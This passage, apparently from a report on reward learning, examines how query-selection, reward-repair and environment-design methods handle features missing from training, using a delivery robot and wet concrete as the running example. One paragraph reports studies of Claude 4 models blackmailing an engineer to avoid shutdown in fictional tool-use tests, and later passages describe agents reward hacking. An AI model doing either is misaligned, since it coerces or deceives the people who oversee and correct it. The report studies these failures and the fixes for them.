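A language model can already predict the answers to many preference questions that nobody asked. For example, it can predict from its training text that a grieving person would not want a reply in limericks. On this view, pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) supplies sensible defaults, and preference comparisons only need to adjust them.

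Some evidence supports this. Before Wu and Choudhury applied DIAL, a reward model trained on just ten labelled safety comparisons judged about 84% of thousands of others correctly. Ten examples can't cover that many cases, so the model must have relied heavily on what it had learned before that training. The benefits of anchoring also suggest that the original model's representations contain something worth keeping.

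But different pretrained models supply different defaults. Christian and colleagues, who found that reward models built from Llama and Gemma inherit different values, also compared the underlying language models. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" when asked for the greatest thing ever. This held in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the difference mostly grew with model size. Both answers are sensible, but a developer who chooses a base model for its speed or price also gets its default.

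Keeping a reward model close to its base model may preserve these differences along with the useful knowledge. Christian and colleagues examined two reward models whose training included a penalty for preserving the base model's ability to generate text. They found that a clear gap between the Llama and Gemma versions remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, but they did not isolate the penalty's effect. Le and colleagues did not test whether anchoring also preserves such differences.

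Pretraining can also give a model bad default behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional tests, where the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. Nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this left a gap, in which the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character rather than to the situation.

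The reward model seems to have had the same gap. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples similar to the tests, using a language model to remove those with bad behaviour, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples by the reward model's scores worked even worse. The researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in this setting, though they report no separate measurement of its accuracy.

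Closing the gap did not require examples of every situation. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on these tests as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the tools were never useful for the task. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Developers can therefore improve the defaults, and that is a better reason to rely on them than the claim that they start out sensible.

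But the developers first had to discover the bad default. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also other concerning behaviour in a broader range of simulated deployments.

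## What is gained and lost by asking only questions that affect current decisions?

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so a system that learns from preference queries needs a rule for choosing them. It could ask only questions whose answers might change what it does in its current environment. This rule avoids many questions, but on a campus without wet concrete, the delivery robot would never ask about it, because no answer could change its route.

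### Three ways to choose a query

Information gain, the usual criterion, is the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights:

information gain(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w after the answer to Q)]

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the reward posterior is. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain candidate has an entropy of 0. E is the average over the possible answers. Recent work such as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this criterion to choose comparisons for reward models.

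Ellis and colleagues object that many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, yet information gain gives a query credit for telling them apart. Information gain also treats a weight that matters for only a few trajectories as no less important than one that matters for all.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for questions that could prevent an expensive mistake. Their method takes two candidate sets of weights, w and w′, finds the best route under each, and scores the pair:

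score(w, w′) = P(w) × P(w′) × (loss from following w′ if w is true + loss from following w if w′ is true)

The system then asks the person to choose between the two routes in the highest-scoring pair. Wilde and colleagues measure each loss as a ratio of costs. Ellis and colleagues restate it as a difference in reward, which is easier to apply to the delivery robot.

Ellis and colleagues propose a criterion of their own, in which the designer chooses an alignment metric f. The metric is higher the more alike two rewards are in whatever respect the designer cares about:

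score(Q) = E[f(R_w, R_w′)], with w and w′ drawn independently from the posterior after the answer to Q

Ideally, f would compare the learned reward with the true reward. The true reward is unknown, so the system uses one of the two draws instead. Once all plausible rewards lead to the same behavior, it doesn't matter which of them is true.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the wet concrete and has not yet asked about either surface. The lawn penalty is 0.5 or 2 points per metre, with equal probability. Concrete is harmless with a probability of 90% and costs 4 points per metre with a probability of 10%. The robot can ask one question:

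- **Lawn:** 20 minutes on paths, or 10 minutes with 10 metres of lawn?
- **Concrete:** the 10-minute detour, or the 6-minute shortcut over 3 metres of concrete?

For the alignment metric, let f be 1 if two rewards choose the same route at this site and 0 if they don't. The person makes mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

| Criterion | Lawn question | Concrete question |
|---|---|---|
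| Information gain | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Maximum regret score | 0 | 1.08 |
| Chance that two plausible rewards agree on the route (82% before asking) | 82% | 97% |
| Improvement in the robot's expected score | 0 | 0.73 points |

The lawn question has the higher information gain because the robot is more unsure about lawn. But the answer would be useless at this site because neither route crosses any lawn. The concrete question scores higher on the other criteria. Its regret score, for example, is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4 + 8), because the wrong route loses 4 points if concrete is harmless and 8 if it is not.

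The last row of the table shows the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision. Researchers sometimes use entropy reduction as a proxy for this value. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for choosing among designs with competing objectives, scores preference queries this way. The proxy fails for the lawn question, which removes nearly a full bit of uncertainty without improving the decision.

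### What is an answer about concrete worth?

If the robot acts on its average expectation at the concrete site, it takes the shortcut. If it first gets a truthful answer, it takes the shortcut when concrete is harmless and the detour when it is not:

without asking: 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−18) = −7.2

after asking: 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−10) = −6.4

The answer is therefore worth 0.8 points, or 0.73 if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the training environment the same answer is worth 0, because no route there crosses concrete. A robot that considers only its training environment will correctly calculate that the answer is worth nothing there, so it will never ask.

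Now suppose the robot will make 1,000 deliveries after training and 1% of them will involve this choice. A truthful answer during training is then worth 1,000 × 1% × 0.8 = 8 points. If the effort of answering is equivalent to losing 2 points, the robot should ask. If only one delivery in a thousand involves this choice, the answer is worth 0.8 points and the robot shouldn't ask.

So the conclusion depends on which environments the designer considers, how often the designer expects them to occur, and the assumed 10% chance that concrete is harmful. The designer has to guess both numbers, and not thinking of concrete has the same effect as guessing zero.

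Information gain doesn't depend on any list of environments, so the question about concrete scores 0.40 bits even during training, provided the robot can show or describe a route over concrete. The question is wasteful if only current decisions count, but it would protect the robot later. If the robot can only offer routes that exist on the training campus, though, it can't ask about concrete under any criterion.

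Choosing questions by information gain also gives poor protection against unlikely disasters. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that concrete is harmful, but if it is, each metre loses 400 points. The shortcut's average score is still −7.2, so the robot takes it. A truthful answer is now worth 1.2 points, more than before. But the robot is almost certain that concrete is harmless, so asking about it can gain at most 0.011 bits, and the robot would ask almost any question about lawn first.

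### Good behaviour from poorly learned weights

Narrow questions can work well with few answers. In one of Wilde and colleagues' simulations, a mobile robot had to find its way between two places while a user liked or disliked traffic in each of 18 areas. The robot had to learn 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. With questions chosen by maximum regret, it found the user's best route after five answers in nearly all trials. With questions chosen by information gain, the average route was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight answers.

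The robot learned the weights equally badly under both methods. It could still find the right route because it had few to choose from. Wilde and colleagues sampled between 5 and 32 candidate routes for each start and goal, and five yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 32.

Narrow questions can also be easier to answer, because the user chooses between routes that differ a lot in quality. In a driving simulation, the simulated user gave the correct answer with an average probability of 94% when questions were selected by maximum regret and 84% when they were selected by information gain.

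Wilde and colleagues then tested whether success on one task predicts success on another. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users. In training, they measured how much worse the chosen route was than the best one and how far the estimated weights were from the true ones. The table shows how strongly each of these errors correlated with the route error in new scenarios.

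| Task | Route error in training | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving with more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | No correlation | No correlation |

In the driving task, the new scenarios changed where another car started. Features such as speed and staying in lane matter on every drive, so a system that drives well in one scenario has probably learned something useful for the next. The mobile robot's features were local, because each recorded travel through a particular area. A new start and goal can lead through areas that made no difference to the old task. Wet concrete is also a local feature, so the delivery robot's designer would learn very little from a perfect record on the training campus about how it would perform elsewhere.

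In the driving task, weight estimates very close to the true values produced the best behaviour in every new scenario. But learning systems rarely get that close after only a few questions, and moderately accurate weights poorly predicted what would happen.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same trade more explicitly. In its introductory example, a robot can take four steps to collect food for a person and can ask how much the person likes each item. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot can solve the task by asking about only the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four. If it could later take six steps and reach the pear, it could not tell whether the detour was worthwhile.

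Their method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. They tested it on a simulated swimming robot that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, its regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for questions chosen for information gain about the reward and 11.8 for random questions. The learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. The method needed about 40 hours of computing in this task, while the simpler methods took two or three.

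Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well". They suggest that a future version could look for a reward that works across a distribution of environments. That version would count the pear if it is within reach in some of those environments.

### Choosing questions for a known destination

The criterion of Ellis and colleagues can account for such a change of environment. One of their metrics measures how well one reward predicts the choices implied by another on a set of test comparisons. A second compares two rewards' rankings of a set of sample trajectories, and a third is the EPIC distance from the maze experiment described earlier. Ellis and colleagues recommend choosing test comparisons and sample trajectories that represent the deployment environment, even if the system can ask people only about the training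 environment.

They tried this in three settings, with simulated people answering the questions:

| Where the system asked | Where it would use the reward | What it had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial trajectories with 15 features | Trajectories in which 10 of the 15 features follow a different distribution | 15 weights |
| A simulated Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient | A simulated Jaco arm doing the same task | Where the patient wants the spoon |
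| Comments on r/askvet, a Reddit forum about animal health | Comments on r/askphilosophy | Weights on 11 measures, such as sentiment and reading difficulty |

In all three, their method learned rewards that suited the new setting better than those learned using information gain with the same number of questions, with improvements of up to 85%. The best version was usually the one whose metric matched the final test. On Reddit, however, the version that predicted choices also did better on the ranking measure, perhaps because the system picks questions one at a time without planning ahead.

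This is good evidence that knowing the target environment makes questions more efficient. But the method needs sample trajectories or comparisons from that environment before it can choose a question, so the result doesn't show that the method protects against unforeseen changes. For example, someone who has samples from a campus with wet concrete already knows that the robot will encounter it.

The experiments also didn't include a feature that was missing from training. All 15 artificial features varied in the source environment, so information gain would eventually have learned their weights too, only more slowly.

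Even if no training question can involve concrete, the method could still warn the designer of a problem. In the delivery example, two plausible rewards agree on the route at the concrete site with 82% probability. If no available question raises that figure, the designer knows that the training environment can't settle a choice the robot will have to make. The designer could then look for other ways to ask. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), for example, generates new environments for this purpose.

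*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to medicine. Clinicians compare two sets of treatment outcomes, and the method picks the comparison expected to reveal the most about the treatment's effect, averaged over the patients the result is meant for. This also makes good use of a small number of answers, but it relies on a correct description of those patients.

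Merker and colleagues ask about what earlier teaching left out, so they don't need to forecast where the robot will go. Their flat priors leave nearly all the uncertainty in the poorly taught features, so ordinary information gain selects trajectories that differ in those features. With this method, the delivery robot would ask about concrete before asking more about lawn. Concrete would still have to be on the list of features, and the robot would need trajectories that cross different amounts of it.

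### Repairing the reward later

Instead of anticipating every surface, a designer might correct the robot when it goes wrong. Amin and colleagues' limit on the number of surprises, discussed earlier, gives this approach some theoretical support. They also prove that if an agent reaches a point where no possible task could make it err again, it must have learned the person's background reward to within the tolerance. But an agent that can't choose its own tasks has no way to ensure that it reaches this point.

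Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to add to a proxy reward that a designer wrote. In one task, the proxy rewards a group of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast but leaves everyone behind them stuck.

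In each round, PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and collects preferences between that agent's behaviour and the behaviour of a reference agent, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If a preference matches the proxy reward's ranking, training keeps the correction for those trajectories close to zero. If it doesn't, training mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour and leaves the score of the preferred behaviour unchanged.

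Asking only questions that affect current decisions can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a choice among n options where the proxy overrates one bad option but otherwise ranks the best one highest. A single comparison with the reference agent corrects the reward, whereas randomly chosen comparisons take n/2 attempts on average to find the bad option.

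After two rounds, PBRR did better than every alternative in simulations of pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment for diabetes, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. It matched the best alternative in simulated traffic. Each round used 361 simulated preferences in traffic and the grid world, 1,521 in the insulin task, and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The alternatives needed more, but collecting this many answers from real people would still be a lot of work.

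The grid world also shows that questions can be too narrow even for the current environment. Its proxy reward gives the robot points for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. One competing method asked only for preferences between trajectories from the robot's current policy. Those preferences raised the scores of the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the robot kept returning to that area and never explored the upper half of the grid.

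Comparisons with a reference agent avoided this problem. A randomly initialised reference agent worked about as well as a good one. The benefit seems to come from the reference agent going to different places from the current agent, so that people's answers cover behaviour the current agent would not have shown them.

However, repair can stop too soon. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a case with four options where one comparison moves the agent from a bad option to one that beats the reference. The next preference agrees with the reward, so the method makes no further changes, and the agent never moves to a still better option that the proxy underrates. Their theorem about the version they tested allows this, because it guarantees only that, with unlimited, error-free preferences, the agent ends up at least as good as the reference, which may not be very good.

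The experiments repaired each reward in the environment where the agent had gone wrong, so they do not test whether a repaired reward works in a new one. Even in the original environment, new agents trained on the repaired reward for the insulin task did well at first, but their performance deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair.

### When does repair come too late?

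Suppose again that 10 of the delivery robot's 1,000 deliveries involve the choice at the wet concrete. Each time the robot takes the shortcut without having asked, the expected loss compared with knowing the answer is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points. If nobody ever corrects it, the total over ten crossings is 8 points. If someone notices the first bad crossing and corrects the reward at once, the total is only 0.8. More generally:

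expected cost of waiting = chance of harm × loss per mistake × mistakes before the repair

Fixing mistakes promptly therefore removes nine tenths of the benefit of asking during training. If the burden of answering a question is 2 points, the designer should wait. This is a strong argument for narrow questions when mistakes are minor, visible and easy to correct. Many of a delivery robot's mistakes are probably of this kind.

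The argument weakens when mistakes accumulate before the repair. A company might run 100 robots with the same learned reward and send them all over wet concrete on the same morning. The expected loss before anyone can send a correction is then 80 points, far more than the 2 points lost by asking a question beforehand. The same problem arises with a single robot if it crosses the concrete many times before anyone notices the damage.

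Repair also can't undo the first mistake. In the version where each metre of concrete loses 400 points, the first bad crossing loses about 1,200. Because the chance of harm is one in a thousand, the expected loss from waiting under the formula is only 1.2 points, so the robot should still not lose 2 points by asking a question. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a rule that gives bad cases more weight than an average does.

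The PBRR experiments avoided this difficulty by making the mistakes in simulation. In the insulin task, if a simulated patient died, the next training episode started with a living one. A designer with a good simulator can let the agent fail there, repair the reward, and only then deploy the agent. But a simulated campus modeled on the training campus would have no wet concrete either, so the robot would still make its first bad crossing on the real campus.

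## Can the missing questions be asked before deployment?

A simulated copy of the training campus has no wet concrete, but a designer can turn a path into wet concrete in seconds and ask a person whether the robot should cross it. Several methods search for questions like this automatically by varying the environment, the behaviour that people see in it, or the feature that a question is about.

### Letting the robot choose the next test

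Engineers often write a reward that works in a few environments, test it in others until it fails, and then revise it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the next test environment. The designer responds with a new proxy reward, which works in the environments tested so far but may be wrong elsewhere.

The robot treats each proxy as evidence about the true reward, using a formula from inverse reward design:

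P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour the proxy produces)

A designer with true weights w is most likely to write a proxy that produces good behaviour, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The probability that the designer writes a given proxy depends only on the behaviour it produces. On the training campus, a proxy that ignores concrete and one that penalises it produce the same routes, so the designer's choice between them gives no information about the true weight on concrete.

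Suppose the robot proposes a campus with the 6-minute shortcut over concrete and the 10-minute detour. The designer can write a proxy that favors the shortcut or one that favors the detour. With only two proxies, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. If β is 1, the designer's choice provides 0.40 bits of information on average, as much as asking the question about concrete directly.

Ideally, the robot would propose the environments that most improve its behaviour in deployment. The criterion of Ellis and colleagues aims at this but needs examples from the deployment environment. He and Dragan assume that the robot has none, so they use information gain. For each proposal, the robot does the following:

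1. It represents its beliefs with 500 candidate sets of weights.
2. It picks 64 environments at random from a large development set.
3. It plans the best behaviour for the candidates in each environment and estimates how much the designer's next proxy would reduce its uncertainty.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment and updates its beliefs with the new proxy.

In the driving task, each proposal took about four minutes to compute. A simulated car had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features: speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. The environments differed only in where the other cars and the cones started. There were about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment, far too many for a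 designer to check by hand.

With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those where cars and cones were closest. Some of its most useful proposals looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash. The crowded environments tended to repeat problems the designer had already fixed.

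The robot's proposals exposed failures even though it wasn't searching for them. This makes sense because an environment is informative when plausible rewards lead to different behaviour there, and the current reward is most likely to be wrong in those same environments.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted how often the resulting behaviour broke seven rules, including rules against collisions, speeding and jerky driving. Information gain led to the fewest violations on average.

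In several of the proposed environments, the car narrowly missed another car without breaking any rule. A search for rule violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have overlooked these cases. Asking a person has the advantage that they can object to behaviour that no rule forbids.

### Designing for one environment at a time

Writing one reward that works in every test environment gets harder as the number of environments grows, because fixing the reward for one environment may break it for another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot then combines these rewards the same way it combines answers to preference queries.

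No single environment then has to contain every feature. Suppose the robot learns on one campus that people would spend half a minute to avoid a metre of lawn, and on another that they would spend four minutes to avoid a metre of wet concrete. It can work out that a metre of wet concrete is as bad as eight metres of lawn, even though neither campus contained both.

In studies with 30 people designing rewards for a grid world and 60 designing them for a robot arm, this approach took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In another study with five types of terrain, it helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. It did about as well as writing a single reward when each environment contained only two or all five.

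However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the behaviour that the reward should produce, so the studies measure how well people can express a known aim, not whether they would remember to consider concrete. The robot in He and Dragan's study can also accept a separate reward for each environment. When it did, choosing environments by information gain still beat the alternatives.

### Designing environments where plausible rewards disagree

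The same idea works with preference queries. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two nested searches to design a new environment for each question.

The inner search takes one environment and samples many sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs. It keeps a few sets that differ strongly and plans the best route for each. It then picks the pair of routes whose comparison would provide the most information. The outer search changes the environment and repeats the inner search, using earlier results to decide which changes to try next.

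On the delivery robot's training campus, one set of weights might treat concrete as harmless and another might penalise it heavily. Both would lead to the same route, so the robot would have no alternative routes to ask about. If the outer search turns part of the route into wet concrete, the first set of weights leads to the shortcut and the second to the detour. The robot has then found the missing question of which route is better.

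Tung and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a table, and a robot delivering food through streets. The system could change the wind, the positions of objects on the table, and the street surfaces. With simulated users, one established method kept the environment fixed and compared routes based on its current best estimate of the reward. Its accuracy plateaued at about 60%, and it stopped producing informative questions after about eight rounds.

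In another test of the system, 25 people answered six questions per task. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | CRED | Random routes in random environments | Fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. The researchers also told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads, so they could calculate the true reward.

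Random environments are a serious alternative because they are much easier to produce. In simulation, random routes in random environments were competitive with CRED on the delivery task. These routes didn't have to reach the destination, which let their features vary more. But Tung and colleagues found that the routes were harder for people to judge, which limits the method's usefulness if people's answers are unreliable.

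These correlations measure how well the system learned the reward, not how the robot behaved in a new environment. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, did test new environments. The system learned a reward from one grid map and then used it on three others with the same four types of terrain. In a second test, it trained on a small street network with distances between 1 and 5 and was then tested on real street data with distances of up to 405. The paper concludes that the learned rewards generalise well.

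Both tests changed the arrangement or amount of familiar features. A weighted sum handles such changes well if the weights are right, because a street that is a hundred times longer loses a hundred times as many points. The researchers say they assume the robot knows all the relevant features.

### How many environments are enough?

Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward. Their proof changes the true weights in a direction that the environment never tests. For the delivery robot, this direction is the weight on concrete. If the true weight is −4, the detour scores 8 points more than the shortcut. Raising the weight by more than 8/3 makes the shortcut score higher, yet the altered reward still fits every answer from the training campus.

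They then checked 200 randomly generated layouts of a tiny grid with two types of cell. Some layouts allowed only a narrow range of rewards, while others allowed a wide range. In a separate pair of layouts, teaching in the first produced a reward that worked in both, but teaching in the second did not. A designer may therefore gain more by choosing a better environment to teach in than by collecting more feedback in a poor one.

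The Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching algorithm chooses both the environments and the feedback. It first lists every distinct constraint on the reward weights that feedback in the training environments could provide. It picks the environment that offers the most constraints, then keeps adding whichever environment contributes the most new ones until the whole list is covered. It then chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

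Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm on two kinds of grid world, one with lava and one without. Each kind had 50 layouts, 10 of which they held back for testing. On the held-back layouts, the learned rewards had no regret in the worlds without lava and almost none in those with it. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantially more regret in the worlds without lava and some in those with it. When the feedback consisted of comparisons, the algorithm used an average of 6.3 layouts without lava and 7.5 with it.

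The type of feedback also matters. With a small budget, a demonstration constrains the reward more than a comparison does, because it shows that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative at each step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons constrain the reward most, because they can also rank two bad routes. An emergency stop conveys the least because it compares a route only with halting partway along it, which reveals nothing about features elsewhere. In the lava worlds, emergency stops required 12 layouts on average.

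The algorithm is designed for a teacher who already knows the true reward and never makes mistakes. A robot that has to ask questions doesn't know the true reward, but it can still calculate in advance which feature differences each environment offers.

The low regret also depends on the training and test layouts coming from the same distribution. If none of the training layouts contained wet concrete, the list of constraints would not include it. The algorithm would then cover its entire list without asking about concrete.

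### Asking about behaviour nobody wants

Sometimes the training environment contains the deciding feature, but good behaviour never involves it. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop one for $7. During this process the program never wrongly chooses an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise them, and the program buys one the next time it shops.

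The system asks Alice to choose between rewards based on which flight each would lead an agent to buy. It can offer two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the $7 flight to both, but when she chooses the reward that leads to the $8 flight, the system learns that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

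In simulations with 20 features, the system learned from one environment and then acted in many new ones. Asking about small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing the sets by information gain lowered it further. Small sets work better because the answers also show how people rank the behaviours that aren't the best, while the ordinary method learns only which behaviour is best.

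This would help the delivery robot if its training campus had some wet concrete in a corner that no sensible route crossed. The robot could show two bad routes and ask which is worse. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

ReQueST, a method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), generates imaginary behaviour instead. It uses one learned model to produce starting situations and another to predict what happens next. A person then scores the results. The system looks for four kinds of behaviour:

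- **Uncertain:** the learned reward might be far off, so a score is likely to change it.
- **High-scoring:** if the behaviour is actually bad, the person can correct the reward before an agent exploits it.
- **Low-scoring:** the person can judge dangerous situations without the robot entering them.
- **Novel:** the behaviour differs from what the system has already collected.

A search for high-scoring behaviour might have produced the fast spin that Tien and colleagues saw in their reaching robot, and a person could have rejected it early. However, Reddy and colleagues also keep the imaginary behaviour close to what is realistic under the learned models, so that people can understand it. Models that learned only from a campus without wet concrete would be unlikely to produce examples containing it.

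### Asking about what earlier teaching neglected

A feature can also remain unclear because people paid little attention to it while demonstrating a task. The method of Merker and colleagues identifies such features from their variance in the demonstrations and discards the robot's beliefs about them, which directs its questions at them. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant to the task, and the method holds their weights near zero. When the robot asks a question, it can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on it.

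The experiments simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. In each task, four features mattered, and four others, such as the distance to a banana, did not. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the important features. After five questions, the new method did 13.0% better on a measure of true reward than the standard method, which keeps everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations. After ten questions, it did 11.3% better.

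The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, where the demonstrations had left out both the distance to a nearby person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that suppressed the irrelevant features but kept the robot's beliefs about the neglected ones improved less. A robot that keeps these beliefs has to use its first few questions to correct them.

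In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, telling people which feature to consider helped at first but reduced performance later. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. The usual limit on the length of the weight vector made this worse, because the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the named feature grew.

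Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions in each of two versions of the coffee task. Resetting the robot's beliefs significantly improved the learned reward, as did explaining what the robot was unsure about, and doing both helped more than the separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants did not significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

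People watched simulated motions because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would have prevented accidents but also removed the bad behaviour that people needed to see and reject. So even a team with a real robot may need a simulator to ask the most useful questions.

In the study with people, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test how well the robot can find them. In simulation, the robot sometimes flagged a well-taught feature by mistake and performed worse until new answers replaced the evidence it had discarded. For the delivery robot, failing to flag a neglected feature would be worse. A language model might judge wet concrete irrelevant to delivering parcels, and the robot would then assume a weight near zero and have little reason to ask about it.

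### When a feature matters only in some conditions

The methods so far give each feature a single weight, but people may mind the robot crossing concrete only when the concrete is wet. A robot that asks only about dry concrete would learn a weight near zero and might then apply it to wet concrete.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) lets a feature's importance depend on the situation. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only if the stove is hot. To learn this, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a named feature. If the feature is distance from a laptop, holding an empty mug beside the laptop respects it better than holding a full mug in the same place.

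The researchers call the results calibrated features. A simulated person first answered 100 or 300 preliminary questions of this kind. The robot then needed about a tenth as many ordinary preference queries as competing methods to learn an equally accurate reward. With only five to ten ordinary queries, its rewards were up to 15% more accurate. The competing methods had the same number of preliminary questions, so the comparison is fair, but counting only the ordinary queries understates the total effort.

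In a 12-person study, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. The ratings improved with more training questions but levelled off between 50 and 100. Six participants broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five different patterns.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that randomly chosen situations can miss important combinations. In simulation, their robot failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. A delivery robot could likewise ask many questions about concrete and about rain without asking about concrete in the rain.

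### What if nobody thought of wet concrete?

All these methods need a way to represent the missing element before they can be used to ask about it. He and Dragan say that theirs works best when the development environments include every situation the robot could meet in deployment, and that otherwise the robot may fail in unanticipated ways. Their experiment was favourable in this respect because the deployment environments had the same kinds of cars, cones and features, and the other cars just started within a tighter range around the robot's car.

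What the delivery robot can ask depends on what its designers have already included:

| Before deployment | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| Concrete is on the feature list and a simulator can add it to a route | Show a route over concrete and ask |
| The training campus has concrete, but no good route crosses it | Show a bad route over concrete and ask |
| Concrete is on the list, but no environment or simulator includes it | Record that the weight is unknown, and perhaps ask in words |
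| Concrete is not on the list | Nothing, unless someone notices the omission |

The first two rows improve on trial and error because the designer only has to list concrete as something that might matter, and the robot can work out whether the answer would affect its choices. Listing possibilities is much easier than setting their weights correctly, and language models can help by suggesting features from a description of the task. But every added feature may require more questions, and someone has to build it into the simulator.

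In the third row, the robot can at least recognize that it is uncertain about concrete. It can't show people a route over concrete, but it can keep its original 10% probability that concrete is harmful and use it when planning. Whether people could reliably answer a question in words is a separate problem.

In the last row, the robot compares a 6-minute route with a 10-minute route and takes the shorter one with complete confidence. A person watching a simulated route might notice that something is missing, but only if the simulator shows the wet concrete.

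He and Dragan do allow designers to add a feature later. The robot then recalculates its beliefs from every earlier proxy, including a weight for the new feature. This can recover information if the earlier environments contained concrete that the robot wasn't measuring, because the designer's proxies led it either across the concrete or around it. If those environments contained no concrete, the robot has only its prior for the new weight.

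## Can people judge situations they have never met?

A designer can ask in words whether the robot should cross three metres of wet concrete to save four minutes, even if neither the training campus nor the simulator has any wet concrete. This is a hypothetical query, because the person answering has to imagine the situation. A simulated route makes that easier, but the person still isn't waiting for a parcel or looking at a damaged path.

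A person's answer can fail in three ways. They might say something different tomorrow. They might give the same answer every time but act differently when the choice is real. Or they might act as they said and regret the choice once they see the result. The last failure matters most for a robot that will rely on the answer for years, and it is the hardest to test.

The experiments on designing new environments reveal little about whether people can judge situations they have never met, because the researchers told or showed participants what to aim for. Better evidence comes from moral psychology, health research and economics.

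### Asking the same question for two weeks

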